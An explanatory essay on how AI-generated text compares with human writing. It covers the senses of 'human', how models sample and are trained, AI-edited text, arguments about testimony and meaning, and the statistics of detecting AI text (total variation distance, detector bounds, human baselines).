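# Is AI-generated text more or less human than human writing? How the difference can be measured

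## What the claim says and the terms it needs

AI-generated text is written by a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of writing to predict what comes next in a passage. Most people first encountered language models through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts its weekly users at 700 million by July 2025. Writers, critics and researchers have made two seemingly opposite claims about how AI-generated text compares with human writing.

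One claim is that AI writing lacks something human. In Literary Hub's *We Banned the Soul from the Building* (2026), Charlotte Donlon calls the missing thing soul, and holds that a program can take in a whole library and still cannot grieve for a father it never loved. Warner (2026), in *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*, argues instead that writing is something people do, so anyone who hands a first draft to ChatGPT has stopped writing and begun doing something else. Bransford (2026), in *If you think AI can write your book*, complains more simply that AI is not good at writing books, though it sometimes comes up with interesting "ideas".

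The other claim is that AI text can be "more human than human". The phrase comes from *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023). In that study, readers judged AI-written personal profiles tuned to seem human to be written by a person 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written. Hancock's explanation, in Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), is that people share assumptions about human writing, such as that it mentions family and sounds informal, and that developers can tune a model's language to fit them.

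Both claims can be true because the critics and the experimenters mean different things by "human". The word has at least four senses in this debate. For example, an AI-generated dating profile can get more votes for "human" than a real person's profile, even though the person it describes doesn't exist.

### Four senses of "human"

A text passes when its reader takes it for a person's work, as when a tenant assumes that the landlord typed a friendly email that a chatbot wrote. Passing depends on the reader as much as on the text. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, participants judged short profiles, some written by models now several generations old, and were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five such users misjudged 1 article in 300. The texts differed as well as the readers,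 so the gap doesn't measure skill alone, but it does show that AI text can't be said to pass or fail in general. Human writing can fail too. In the Jakesch study, nearly half of the verdicts on the human-written profiles were that a machine had written them.

AI text resembles human writing, in the sense used here, when its features (words, sentence lengths, errors, topics) turn up as often as they do in what people write. Resemblance is therefore measured by counting. Suppose a shop owner has a chatbot write two hundred customer reviews. Any one of them might fool a shopper, but together they are nearly all the same length and nearly all cheerful, while real customers ramble, misspell things and complain about the courier. A text can therefore pass as human without resembling human writing. When Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group to label the profiles from their main experiments,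 these raters marked 12.7% of the AI profiles as repetitive and 7.1% of the human ones. Readers who were guessing at the source mostly failed to use this difference.

Quality covers originality as well as skill. If a best man reads out a wedding speech written by a chatbot, and the guests laugh more than they would have at his own, whether the speech is "as good as a human's" depends on whether the human is the best man, a funnier relative, or a professional speechwriter. The human baseline is the writing a researcher chooses for such a comparison, and a claim about quality means little without a stated baseline. Quality can also conflict with resemblance to human writing, since a prize-winning story is unlike most of what people write.

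The last sense, intent, concerns a text's origin. Suppose a widow receives two condolence cards with identical wording, one written by a neighbour and the other sent automatically by the bank's software. The cards are equal in resemblance and quality, and either could pass for the other, yet most people would say that only the neighbour's contains condolences. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about language models, describing their sentences as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Because the wording on the cards is identical, no analysis of it could tell them apart. Experiments and word counts can therefore test claims about passing, resemblance and quality, but not claims about intent.

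Donlon and Warner are mostly talking about intent, and Bransford about quality. "More human than human" is a result about passing as human, and the researchers obtained it with profiles they had selected for their ability to pass.

### How a language model writes

A language model takes a string of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string, and runs the model again on the longer string. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 300-word reply takes about 400 runs of the model.

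The software picks each word partly by chance, and whoever runs the model decides how much chance is involved. Two common settings for this are temperature and top-p. Say the text so far is "The soup was" and the model gives "cold" a probability of 60%, "hot" 25%, "thin" 10% and "grey" 5%. A temperature below 1 favours the more likely words. The software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.7, "cold" rises to about 72% and "grey" drops to 2%. Top-p then removes the least likely words. At a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely words that together reach 90%, here "cold" and "hot", and chooses between them with probabilities of about 78% and 22%.

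Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) used those settings for a large collection of AI text in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. They also tested how much temperature affects whether such text can be recognised. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, answer one set of prompts at three temperatures, and trained a simple classifier to tell the results from human writing using 14 measures of style. The classifier was right 82.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, 80.7% at 0.7 and 79.5% at 1.0, so more randomness made the text only slightly harder to recognise.

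A chatbot user steers the model with a prompt, the message the model replies to. The company that runs the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent to the model with every query. Both are part of the text from which the model predicts its output. Prompts vary widely in how much they contribute to that output. "Write something nice for my aunt's birthday" leaves nearly everything to the model, whereas a page of memories about the aunt, with a request to put them in order, supplies most of what the card will say.

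The probabilities come from training, which Chatterji and colleagues describe in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. In post-training, they adjust the weights again so that the model produces good answers to requests. They may give it example answers to imitate, or reward it when a second model, the grader, scores its answer highly. Developers commonly train the grader to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer.

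The two training stages favour different senses of "human". Pre-training favours resemblance, since it rewards the model for closely predicting what people actually wrote. Post-training rewards something nearer to quality, as judged by raters who look at one answer at a time. Raters may well prefer a tidy, courteous, complete reply that few people would have bothered to write. Because they don't compare answers with each other, they can also reward the same pleasing opening line in thousands of them. A chatbot's usual manner therefore comes only partly from the writing it learned from, and a company can change that manner without training a new model from scratch.

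### Generated, edited and human text

Much of what people do with chatbots falls between human writing and AI-generated text. AI-edited text is text that a person wrote and a language model then reworded, as when someone pastes in a stiff cover letter and asks for a friendlier one. In AI-generated text, the model supplied the wording from the start.

The middle case is common. In a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, about two-thirds of writing-related messages asked for changes to text the user had supplied. That share overstates editing because it includes critique and translation. David Deming, a co-author of the study, gave the Harvard Gazette (2025) the example of cutting 1,000 words to 800. Editing also looks common at work. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which covers Microsoft's office chatbot, Copilot, reports that editing text accounts for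 almost a quarter of all use.

Shan and colleagues measure how heavily a text was edited by counting the fewest words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the edited version, then dividing by the length of the longer of the two. If three words in a ten-word sentence are replaced, the edit ratio is 0.3. Untouched human text has a ratio of 0, and they assign fully generated text a ratio of 1. A model can produce the same ratio by making small changes throughout a text or by rewriting one paragraph. *MixDetect* (2026) therefore estimates separately how many words a model touched and how heavily it changed them.

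Text edited by a model does not simply fall halfway between human and generated text. Shan and colleagues had three models edit 1,000 human documents, including encyclopedia articles, Reddit stories and scientific abstracts. They used 31 different instructions, from fixing the grammar to adding detail, producing 273,420 edited texts. Text that models generated from scratch had a more varied vocabulary than human writing, by about two standard deviations. Editing barely made the vocabulary more varied, but it very consistently lowered the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to function words like "of" and "the".

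The researchers then tested how well a classifier could sort the texts by style alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 at telling edited text from generated text, but 0.80 at telling edited text from human writing. EditLens, a neural detector that other researchers designed for edited text, had the opposite strengths. Its better version scored 0.97 at telling edited text from human writing and 0.85 at telling it from generated text. So editing does leave traces, but mostly outside the features people usually count. The exact figures may not carry over to other models. The three editing models were all openly downloadable and weaker than the best chatbots of late 2026, and one left a noticeably different pattern from the other two.

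Mixed authorship makes it harder to compare AI with human writing. If a researcher collects student essays from 2025 as a human baseline, some of those students will have run their drafts through a chatbot. Their essays will look mostly human by the measures of Shan and colleagues, so they will stay in the baseline and make it slightly more like AI text. The difference between AI and human writing will then appear smaller than it is. The opposite mistake is to count every text with some AI involvement as "AI text", which groups a spell-checked memoir with a novel generated from a one-sentence prompt. People also revise AI text, as when clients ask freelance editors to "humanize" an AI-generated novel.

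Editing also separates intent from wording. The applicant who wrote the stiff cover letter meant what it said, and presumably still does after the chatbot has made it warmer, but some of the sentences are no longer the applicant's own. Rules on AI use don't always make this distinction. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), the Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival bars entrants to its 2026 story contest from using language models to "generate, edit, revise, summarize, or otherwise assist" with a submission.

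### Why the question matters

AI-generated text now makes up a large part of what appears online, and it also reaches people who select manuscripts. Bransford describes literary agents and journals overwhelmed by "slop", a disparaging word for low-quality, mass-produced AI material. These people have to act on some belief about what AI text is, and that belief determines what they look for.

LessWrong's editors, for example, changed their minds about this. The forum's old rules prohibited writing in the stereotypical style of an AI assistant, which is a test of resemblance. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, this amounted to a ban on language models that the editors enforced mostly on newcomers. When they revised the policy in March 2026, they started from the argument about testimony, which concerns intent.

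Literary juries face the same choice, with more at stake for the writer. In 2026 Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. A judge, Sharma Taylor, had praised the story's "voice of restraint and quiet authority". The Spectator's *AI paranoia has come for fiction* (2026) cites her praise as the sort of thing critics say about AI's idea of fine writing. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, ran the story through a detector called Pangram, which flagged all of it. Nazir denies having used AI. Taylor was judging quality, the detector measures resemblance to AI text, and the denial concerns who chose the words. All three could be right, since a person can write a good story in a style that a detector associates with AI.

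## Arguments about whether a text needs a person behind it

The widow with two identical cards might reasonably ask why she should care which one came from the neighbour, since a reader sees only the words and the same words should have the same effect. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, by a LessWrong writer who posts as TsviBT, opens with this objection and tries to answer it.

### The argument from testimony

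TsviBT argues that when people share words, they care about the words but care more about what the writer believes and how the writer came to believe it, and that text from a language model, as of 2025, has no such mental states behind it. On this view, AI text can't do the job that human text does in communication. TsviBT concludes that nobody should post AI text as though a person wrote it, and that readers are unwise to read it that way.

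The objection is, in effect, that text "screens off" thought, to use a phrase from probability theory. One fact screens off another when, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more about the question you are asking. If you know your exact bank balance, learning whether the money arrived in one deposit or ten tells you nothing more about whether you can pay the rent. TsviBT denies that text screens off thought.

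Suppose two pages of a hiking website carry the sentence "The footbridge below the mill has gone." A walker typed one after finding no bridge. A chatbot wrote the other when the site's owner asked it to fill an empty page with realistic trail reports. Suppose also that a reader initially thought there was a 5% chance that the bridge had gone. A walker might report a missing bridge nine times in ten, and mistakenly report a standing bridge as missing one time in a hundred. After reading the walker's sentence, the reader should put the chance at about 83%. The chatbot was equally likely to produce the sentence whether or not the bridge was standing, so its version should leave the chance at 5%. A hiker who knows which page the walker wrote should therefore plan a different route depending on which page they read. A hiker who doesn't know will trust both pages equally, which is TsviBT's complaint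 about unlabelled AI text.

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT argues that testimony involves more than evidence. People who assert things should also stake some reputation on them and answer questions afterwards. Suppose Carol calls Alice a liar, Bob calls her a cheat, and David concludes that she should be thrown out. He thinks he has two witnesses, but Carol and Bob both got their stories from Eve. David can find that out only if each claim comes from someone he can question. On this account, AI text consists largely of unsourced summaries of what people generally say, which can pass for a consensus that nobody reached.

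Several commenters thought TsviBT was far too sure that models have no mind, and pointed to models that run code and correct their own mistakes. TsviBT replied that models may well have the states they need for grammar, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, and still lack the deeper ones that generate new concepts. That answer could prove wrong as models improve, but another commenter pointed out that the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If a model did turn out to have a mind, posting its words under your own name would mean passing off someone else's testimony as yours. LessWrong's moderators took up this version of the argument in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, where they held that it is enough that someone else produced the text. The same complaint applies to human ghostwriters, though one commenter said they never became a problem because they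 cost much more than a few tokens.

TsviBT also argues that in practice the two texts are never identical, because AI text uses worse, vaguer words that seem fine only to an inattentive reader. Better models could make this claim about quality false, but they would not make the chatbot's footbridge report any more useful to a hiker.

### Replies to the argument

TsviBT mostly has in mind text that a model wrote from a short prompt, while the people who replied mostly described long conversations with many rounds of revision or other heavier human involvement. One saw a continuum from asking for a single synonym to pasting in whatever a chatbot returns for a one-line request. TsviBT half accepts this, and says that the objection to AI text weakens the more a person changes the text. But the essay also argues against the middle ground. If the AI text contains something surprising and you haven't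 checked it, you don't know that it's right. If you have checked it, you could write something better yourself. If it contains nothing surprising, there was no reason to post it. The weakest part of this argument is the claim that anyone who has checked the text could write something better. One commenter objected that someone can know a subject thoroughly and write about it badly. Plenty of people also know things best in a language their readers don't speak.

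The LessWrong moderators' March 2026 rule treats a text as model output if a language model wrote it, even if a person then revised it, or if a person wrote it and a model substantially edited it. Such text must go in a labelled block. The rule exempts light editing and facts that a writer found with a model's help.

Dictation caused trouble immediately. One well-known researcher on the site said he dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into prose in his style, and then edits the result. The moderators allowed this where the model made only light changes, and their detection software had scored his posts at zero. Another user who worked in a similar way worried about having to label a whole series of posts. That user later reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them basically useless, and started again by hand, mainly because the dictation lacked the detail needed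 to get the ideas across.

A different reply is that much human writing has little thought behind it either. Readers can't tell whether an anonymous post is sincere, and people pass on rumours without thinking. TsviBT gives the example of once excitedly sharing the news that someone had decoded the Voynich manuscript, a famously unreadable old book, before learning that such announcements appear every few months. TsviBT also answers that you can still question an anonymous author, who might reply. That is a fair response about anonymity, but it doesn't answer the point about rumours. Someone who would have reposted the story whether or not it was true has given readers no more evidence than the chatbot gave about the bridge. The argument is about how a sentence came to be written, and knowing that a human wrote it is only a rough guide to that.

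The most practical reply is that a person can check a text and vouch for it. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, the site's earlier rule, took this approach, asking for at least one minute of work per 50 words and barring any information the poster hadn't verified. When the new rule came in, the researcher who dictates proposed simply declaring that he stood by a piece as much as if he had written it himself. A moderator rejected this as a general test, having seen both new and established users misjudge whether it was true of them.

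How far a person can vouch for a text depends on what the text says. A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined two posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The other is a collection of accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. The 2,000-digit number is just as useful if a model found it, because anyone can check it, but the collection is worthless if a model invented the veterans.

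The commenter was referring to a real post that its author had written with heavy use of the model Claude Opus 4.1. The post included a remark about spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager. The author then published the draft from before the model's involvement, which contained the remark word for word. The most personal sentence in the post was therefore genuine, but readers could not have known that from the final text.

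Some writers apply this distinction to their own work. The programmer Willison (2026) writes anything that expresses an opinion or contains the word "I" himself. He lets models update his software's documentation, but removes any reasons they invent for his design choices. Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* proposes a looser rule for LessWrong, under which a person must improve AI text before posting it, unless the point is to show what a model writes. This rule is mainly about quality, and it would allow a good deal of text that TsviBT wouldn't count as testimony.

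### Whether the words mean anything

Linguists and philosophers have argued over the more basic question of whether a model's sentences mean anything at all. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a set of pairs, each joining an expression to a communicative intent, which is whatever a speaker uses the expression to get across. Someone who says "It's cold in here", for example, may be asking for the window to be shut. To understand an expression is to work back from it to the intent. A system trained only on text is given the expressions without the intents, and Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text can supply the intents.

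Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable, learns to predict B's answers, then cuts the line and poses as B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in similar exchanges, and A is satisfied. When a bear attacks, A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with an object. When they gave much the same plea to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

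The bear example has dated, since a chatbot in 2026 will give sensible advice about a bear. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained purely to predict text, and allowed that a system might learn some meaning from other signals, such as photographs paired with captions. Current chatbots also learn from human ratings of their answers, so the strict claim no longer covers them. The explanation of the catapult episode has lasted better. The reply made sense to A because A assumed that someone was on the line and interpreted the reply accordingly.

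Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer the argument about form with their own pair of identical sentences. Some ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence in a text message. Kurt Gödel proved this, and the only thing Luke has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is one false sentence. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, since Luke has almost none. Luke's message is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back, speaker by speaker, to Peano himself.

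A model's training text has the same history, because it consists of words that people had already used to refer to things. "Peano" in a model's output may therefore refer to Peano for the same reason that it does in Luke's message, but this depends on whether a model counts as part of the community. Mandelkern and Linzen think that chatbots are more like Luke than like the ants, though they don't claim to have a decisive argument. They accept that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, like a small child's, and they leave open whether a model can have one.

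Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that text from a language model has no meaning. In their main example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is, so they naturally take "bat" to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though another reading was more natural. They argue that a model has no such intention, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment.

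That last point is true only of the first step in processing. The model then mixes information from the surrounding words into its encoding of each word, so "bat" gets different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make a broader argument that this doesn't refute. They argue that training teaches a model only which tokens tend to follow which, so any intentions it has would be intentions to predict tokens.

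They still have to explain why chatbots are useful. They answer that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, it may answer that a bat can. You assume it means the animal, because nothing else would fit the question, and you learn something true. Both sides therefore agree that people can learn from AI text. The testimony argument also holds whichever side is right. If Mandelkern and Linzen are correct, the chatbot's sentence about the footbridge does refer to the footbridge, but it is still no evidence that the bridge has gone.

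### Slop that is too good, and slop by people

The arguments so far concern what AI text lacks, but one essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks it has something extra. The essayist accepts that there is far too much of it but rejects the complaint that it is bad. The essayist argues that the typical piece is very good, even too good, like a dish so rich that it makes you ill.

The extra ingredient is a kind of sublimity, the old term in aesthetics for awe mixed with dread. It begins when the viewer recognises a work as AI-made or finds out afterwards. The viewer is revolted by odd details and by the thought that matrix multiplication produced them, and at the same time amazed at how intricate the output is, how much of it there is and how fast it is made. Human work seems dull by comparison, and the essayist expects to keep enjoying it as a rest because it is worse. On this view,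 calling AI output slop is a political mistake, since people who think of AI as shoddy will underestimate what it can do.

The essay describes one person's reactions, mostly to pictures: a drawing from the film *Ex Machina*, made by people to look like a machine's work, and two images from ChatGPT. On writing, the essayist says only that a model would have written the essay better, and admits to not having dared to try. The view is closer to TsviBT's than it looks, because for both writers, learning the source of a work changes what the reader or viewer gets. The essayist denies that authenticity has any colour or flavour of its own, but the whole experience the essay describes depends on knowing where the work came from.

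A LessWrong post, *'Human Slop' and a Captive Audience* (2026), argues that most people write badly and that most books are human slop. As evidence, it suggests walking along a library's shelves, counting the books that appeal to you, and then counting how many of those are written well enough to read to the end. It predicts that there will be very few, even though all the books had found a publisher. But the exercise doesn't separate badly written books from books written for other people. A first-rate welding manual would fail it for nearly everyone. One commenter made a related point about the word "slop", citing Darwin's private diaries, which hardly anyone reads but which are extremely valuable.

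The post is mainly about reading. Its author argues that no one need ever again write something that goes unread, because a language model will read anything and discuss it for hours. One commenter had written 19 diary entries in 14 years, then wrote 26 in about seven months once chatbots could be the audience. Another doubted that this would work for writers who don't instinctively feel that the model is a person. This reverses the testimony problem, because here the reader lacks a mind rather than the writer. The author loves those unread stories as a parent loves a child, because of where they came from, but never suggests that this makes them good.

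### What texts and readers could settle

Some of these claims can be tested. TsviBT expects AI text to be vaguer than human writing and closer to what is already in circulation, and researchers can look for both in large collections of text. The essayist's claim about sublimity can be tested by showing people AI and human work without saying which is which. If people felt awe only after learning the source, the awe would come from that knowledge and not from the work. A fair version of the library exercise would draw books at random and give each one to readers who wanted a book on its subject.

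A simple experiment could test the moderators' doubts about vouching. They warn that a model's edits add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning without the writer noticing. Writers could let a model edit their drafts, approve the results, and a week later mark each sentence they don't believe. The more sentences they mark, the less reliable their approval was.

Researchers can also test whether readers care who is behind a text by giving two groups the same text and telling them different things about its source. This measures the effect of what readers believe, whether or not the belief is true. It can't show whether they are right to care. The footbridge example suggests that they are when they rely on the text as evidence, but it has little bearing on poems.

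The dispute over meaning is much harder to test. The octopus story implies that a system trained only on text will eventually fail to pass as a person, but a system that kept passing wouldn't refute Bender and Koller. They admit that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if translation programs trained on separate collections of text in two languages matched ordinary ones. Their response would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

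Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which no test on text could settle the question. A community's language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and its writing shows exactly the same patterns. A model trained on that writing would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English, and would produce the same output. They take this to show that meaning plays no part in what a model writes. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept all this and say that the two models' identical sentences mean different things, just as "water" would mean something different on a planet where the liquid in the rivers had a different chemistry.

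## What a fair measurement has to compare

Resemblance depends on how often features appear, so measuring it requires comparing two sources of text rather than two individual texts. A source's distribution is the full set of these frequencies, and a standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the total variation distance (TV).

### The distance between two sources

Suppose a researcher collects human and AI reviews of the same kettle, sorts them by how they open, and finds these frequencies:

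| How the review opens | Human reviews | AI reviews | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a verdict ("Great kettle") | 35% | 50% | 15 |
| With the reason for buying it | 25% | 40% | 15 |
| With a complaint | 25% | 5% | 20 |
| Some other way | 15% | 5% | 10 |

The differences add up to 60 points. TV is half of that, or 0.3, because the AI reviews must lose in some rows whatever share they gain in others, so the sum counts that share twice. In symbols, TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, where P(x) and Q(x) are the two sources' frequencies for each kind of text x. TV is 0 when the columns match and 1 when the two sources never produce the same kind of text. You can also get TV by adding up the smaller figure in each row, which gives an overlap of 70%, and subtracting that from 100%.

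The overlap limits how accurately anyone can guess where a text came from. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a guesser who knows both columns exactly and sees equal numbers of human and AI texts. Even that guesser's error rate will be half the overlap, which is 35% here. The best rule for the kettle reviews is to guess "AI" whenever a review opens with a verdict or a reason for buying. This rule correctly identifies 90% of the AI reviews but mislabels 60% of the human ones. The 30-point difference between those rates equals the TV, and no other rule can make it larger.

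The table covers only one feature. The distance between whole texts is at least as large, since a whole review includes its opening. Nobody can calculate that distance directly, because that would require listing every possible text with its probability. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives a way to set a minimum. If a classifier is right on a share *a* of a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, then TV is at least 2*a* − 1. So if a classifier is right 80% of the time, TV is at least 0.6.

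A judge's accuracy gives only a minimum for the difference between AI and human text. Readers in the study by Jakesch and colleagues were right about 52% of the time, which implies a difference of at least 0.04, but a better judge might have separated the same profiles easily. Readers' failure to tell AI text from human text is therefore only weak evidence that the two are similar.

### One text and many texts

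Sadasivan et al. (2025), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, a paper that first circulated in 2023, used TV to set a ceiling on how well any detector can work. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text. Their bound is:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the limit on the kettle rule. At a TV of 0.3, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of human texts can catch at most 40% of AI texts. One that wrongly flags 20% can catch at most 50%, and the limit keeps rising at this rate until a detector that wrongly flags 70% can catch them all. Averaging these limits over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100% gives the formula. For a TV of 0.3, the result is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755, where 0.5 is the score for guessing. For some pairs of sources, the best possible score is lower. In the kettle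 example, the best detector that looks only at openings reaches 0.66.

A TV of 0.3 was realistic when the paper came out. According to Garland, Sadasivan's group estimated distances of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for 300-token passages by GPT-3 models, and smaller distances for more capable models. If the distance keeps shrinking as models improve, the best possible detector will get closer to guessing.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that this conclusion holds for one text at a time. Their example was a Twitter account, where an investigator can read hundreds of posts. If the *n* texts are independent and come from one source, the distance between the two possible batches is at least:

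1 − 2exp(−n·TV²/2)

With a TV of 0.3 and 100 texts, that is 1 − 2exp(−4.5), or about 0.98.

The proof relies on counting, as the kettle reviews can illustrate. Out of 100 reviews from one source, about 60 should open with a verdict or a reason for buying if the source is human, and about 90 if it is AI, so a guesser can draw the line halfway, at 75. A standard result called the Chernoff bound limits how far a count is likely to stray from its average. It puts the chance that a human source reaches 75 at no more than exp(−4.5), or 1.1%, and the same limit applies to the chance that an AI source gets no further than 75. Subtracting both from 1 gives 0.98. The best possible guesser, wrong about 35% of the time with one review, would therefore be wrong no more than 1.1% of the time with 100, and the true figure is below 0.1%.

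The formula is conservative. At a TV of 0.3, it guarantees nothing for fewer than 16 texts, but the same counting already helps with ten. Labeling a source as AI when at least eight of its ten reviews open in one of those two ways would catch 93% of AI sources and wrongly flag 17% of human ones. The number of texts needed rises quickly as the TV shrinks, and at a TV of 0.1 the same 0.98 guarantee takes 900 texts.

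Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on real text, using GPT-2 (2019) to continue news stories and encyclopedia passages and training a simple classifier on word counts. The classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source. GPT-2's output was far easier to recognise than that of current models, so the size of the increase means less than its direction.

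The guarantee depends on conditions that real accounts often don't meet. Posts on one topic resemble each other, and in a second formula from Chakraborty and colleagues, this dependence raises the number of texts required. Someone who writes half their posts by hand and generates the rest matches neither column. A person who always begins with a verdict will reach 100 out of 100 on the kettle test, because one person's reviews are not a random sample of everybody's.

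Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, since one concerns how close the distributions are and the other how much evidence there is. Which one applies depends on whether more text is available. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, points out that anyone can prompt a chatbot repeatedly, whereas a teacher may have one essay. A literary jury with a disputed story is in the teacher's position. Researchers testing whether a particular model writes as people do can collect as many outputs as they like, so they can get a clear answer about the model even when nobody could say whether it wrote a given page.

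### How AI text can seem more human than people's

The same arithmetic explains how AI text can win a guessing game against real people. Suppose that 60% of human dating profiles mention family, and that 90% of AI profiles do. Readers think of family as a human subject, so they say "human" 70% of the time when a profile mentions it and 40% of the time when it doesn't. These figures are also invented. The share of profiles that readers judge to be human is then:

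- for human profiles, 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%
- for AI profiles, 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%

Readers judge the AI profiles to be human nine percentage points more often than the human profiles. If the two kinds are equally common, readers are right only 45.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They treat mentions of family as a sign of human writing, but the AI profiles mention family much more often than people do, and four out of five profiles that leave it out are human.

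A model that mentioned family in exactly 60% of its profiles would score 58%, the same as people, and one that mentioned it every time would score 70%. Here a model can outscore people only by mentioning family more often than they do. The rule that Garland uses for detectors also applies to readers: the rate at which they say "human" can't differ between two collections by more than the TV between them. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, the tuned AI profiles beat the real ones by 14 points, so the two collections must have been at least 0.14 apart, leaving sampling error aside. A "more human than human" result is therefore evidence that the AI text differed from the human text.

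A similar problem affects tests that compare answers instead of profiles. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) uses a version of the Turing test that measures how often a model's answer is more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's answer. Suppose 50% of people answer a question "yes", 30% "no" and 20% "not sure". If a tie counts as half a win, a model that always says "yes" scores 75%, because it beats half the people and ties with the other half. A real person would average 50%. Yet the model never gives two of the three answers, and its total variation distance (TV) from the human answers is 0.5. The paper therefore also reports measures of distance between the full sets of answers. One of them, the Wasserstein distance, accounts for how far apart the answers are, so on a numerical scale a miss by one point counts less than a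 miss by five.

### Which humans, and how much they differ

Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, although every comparison so far has treated it as one category. A schoolchild taking an exam, a mathematician proving a lemma and a novelist revising a paragraph all produce human text, and an AI system's writing may be close to one of these and far from the others. The choice of human baseline can therefore decide the result.

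Schnell gives two studies of detectors as an example. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged 61.3% of them as AI-generated on average. Jiang and colleagues later built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. Both results can be correct because the studies used different human texts and different detectors.

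Garland works out how such variety limits detection at a university that has one essay from each student. If the university insists that no student face more than a 1% risk of a false flag, and one student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from the AI's, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays, however well it is designed. An average over all the students would hide how close that one student's writing is to the AI's.

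Researchers often describe their human baselines poorly. Wei et al. (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 baselines used in tests of AI models and identified shortcomings in the methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, calls for researchers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had. The same details matter in comparisons of writing, because a baseline of paid volunteers with ten minutes each is easier to beat than one of novelists with a month.

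The same AI system can score above or below people, depending on which people it is compared with. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. The task was to name ten words as unrelated to one another as possible, and software scored each list by how far apart the words were in meaning. Several models scored higher than the average person. With its randomness turned up, GPT-4 had an average score higher than 72% of the human scores. But no model matched the average of the top half of people, and the top tenth scored higher still.

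The comparison with the best people is slightly unfair to the models. The researchers chose the top half by their scores on this same test, so the group includes some people who happened to do unusually well that time, while the models' averages include their bad lists. It would be fairer to test the top people again, or to compare the best human lists with the best model lists. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) compared the single best results on a word-association test, and the best human still scored higher, 0.8501 to 0.8251, although the 20 leading models matched ordinary people on average. The result of comparing best scores also depends partly on how many attempts each side had.

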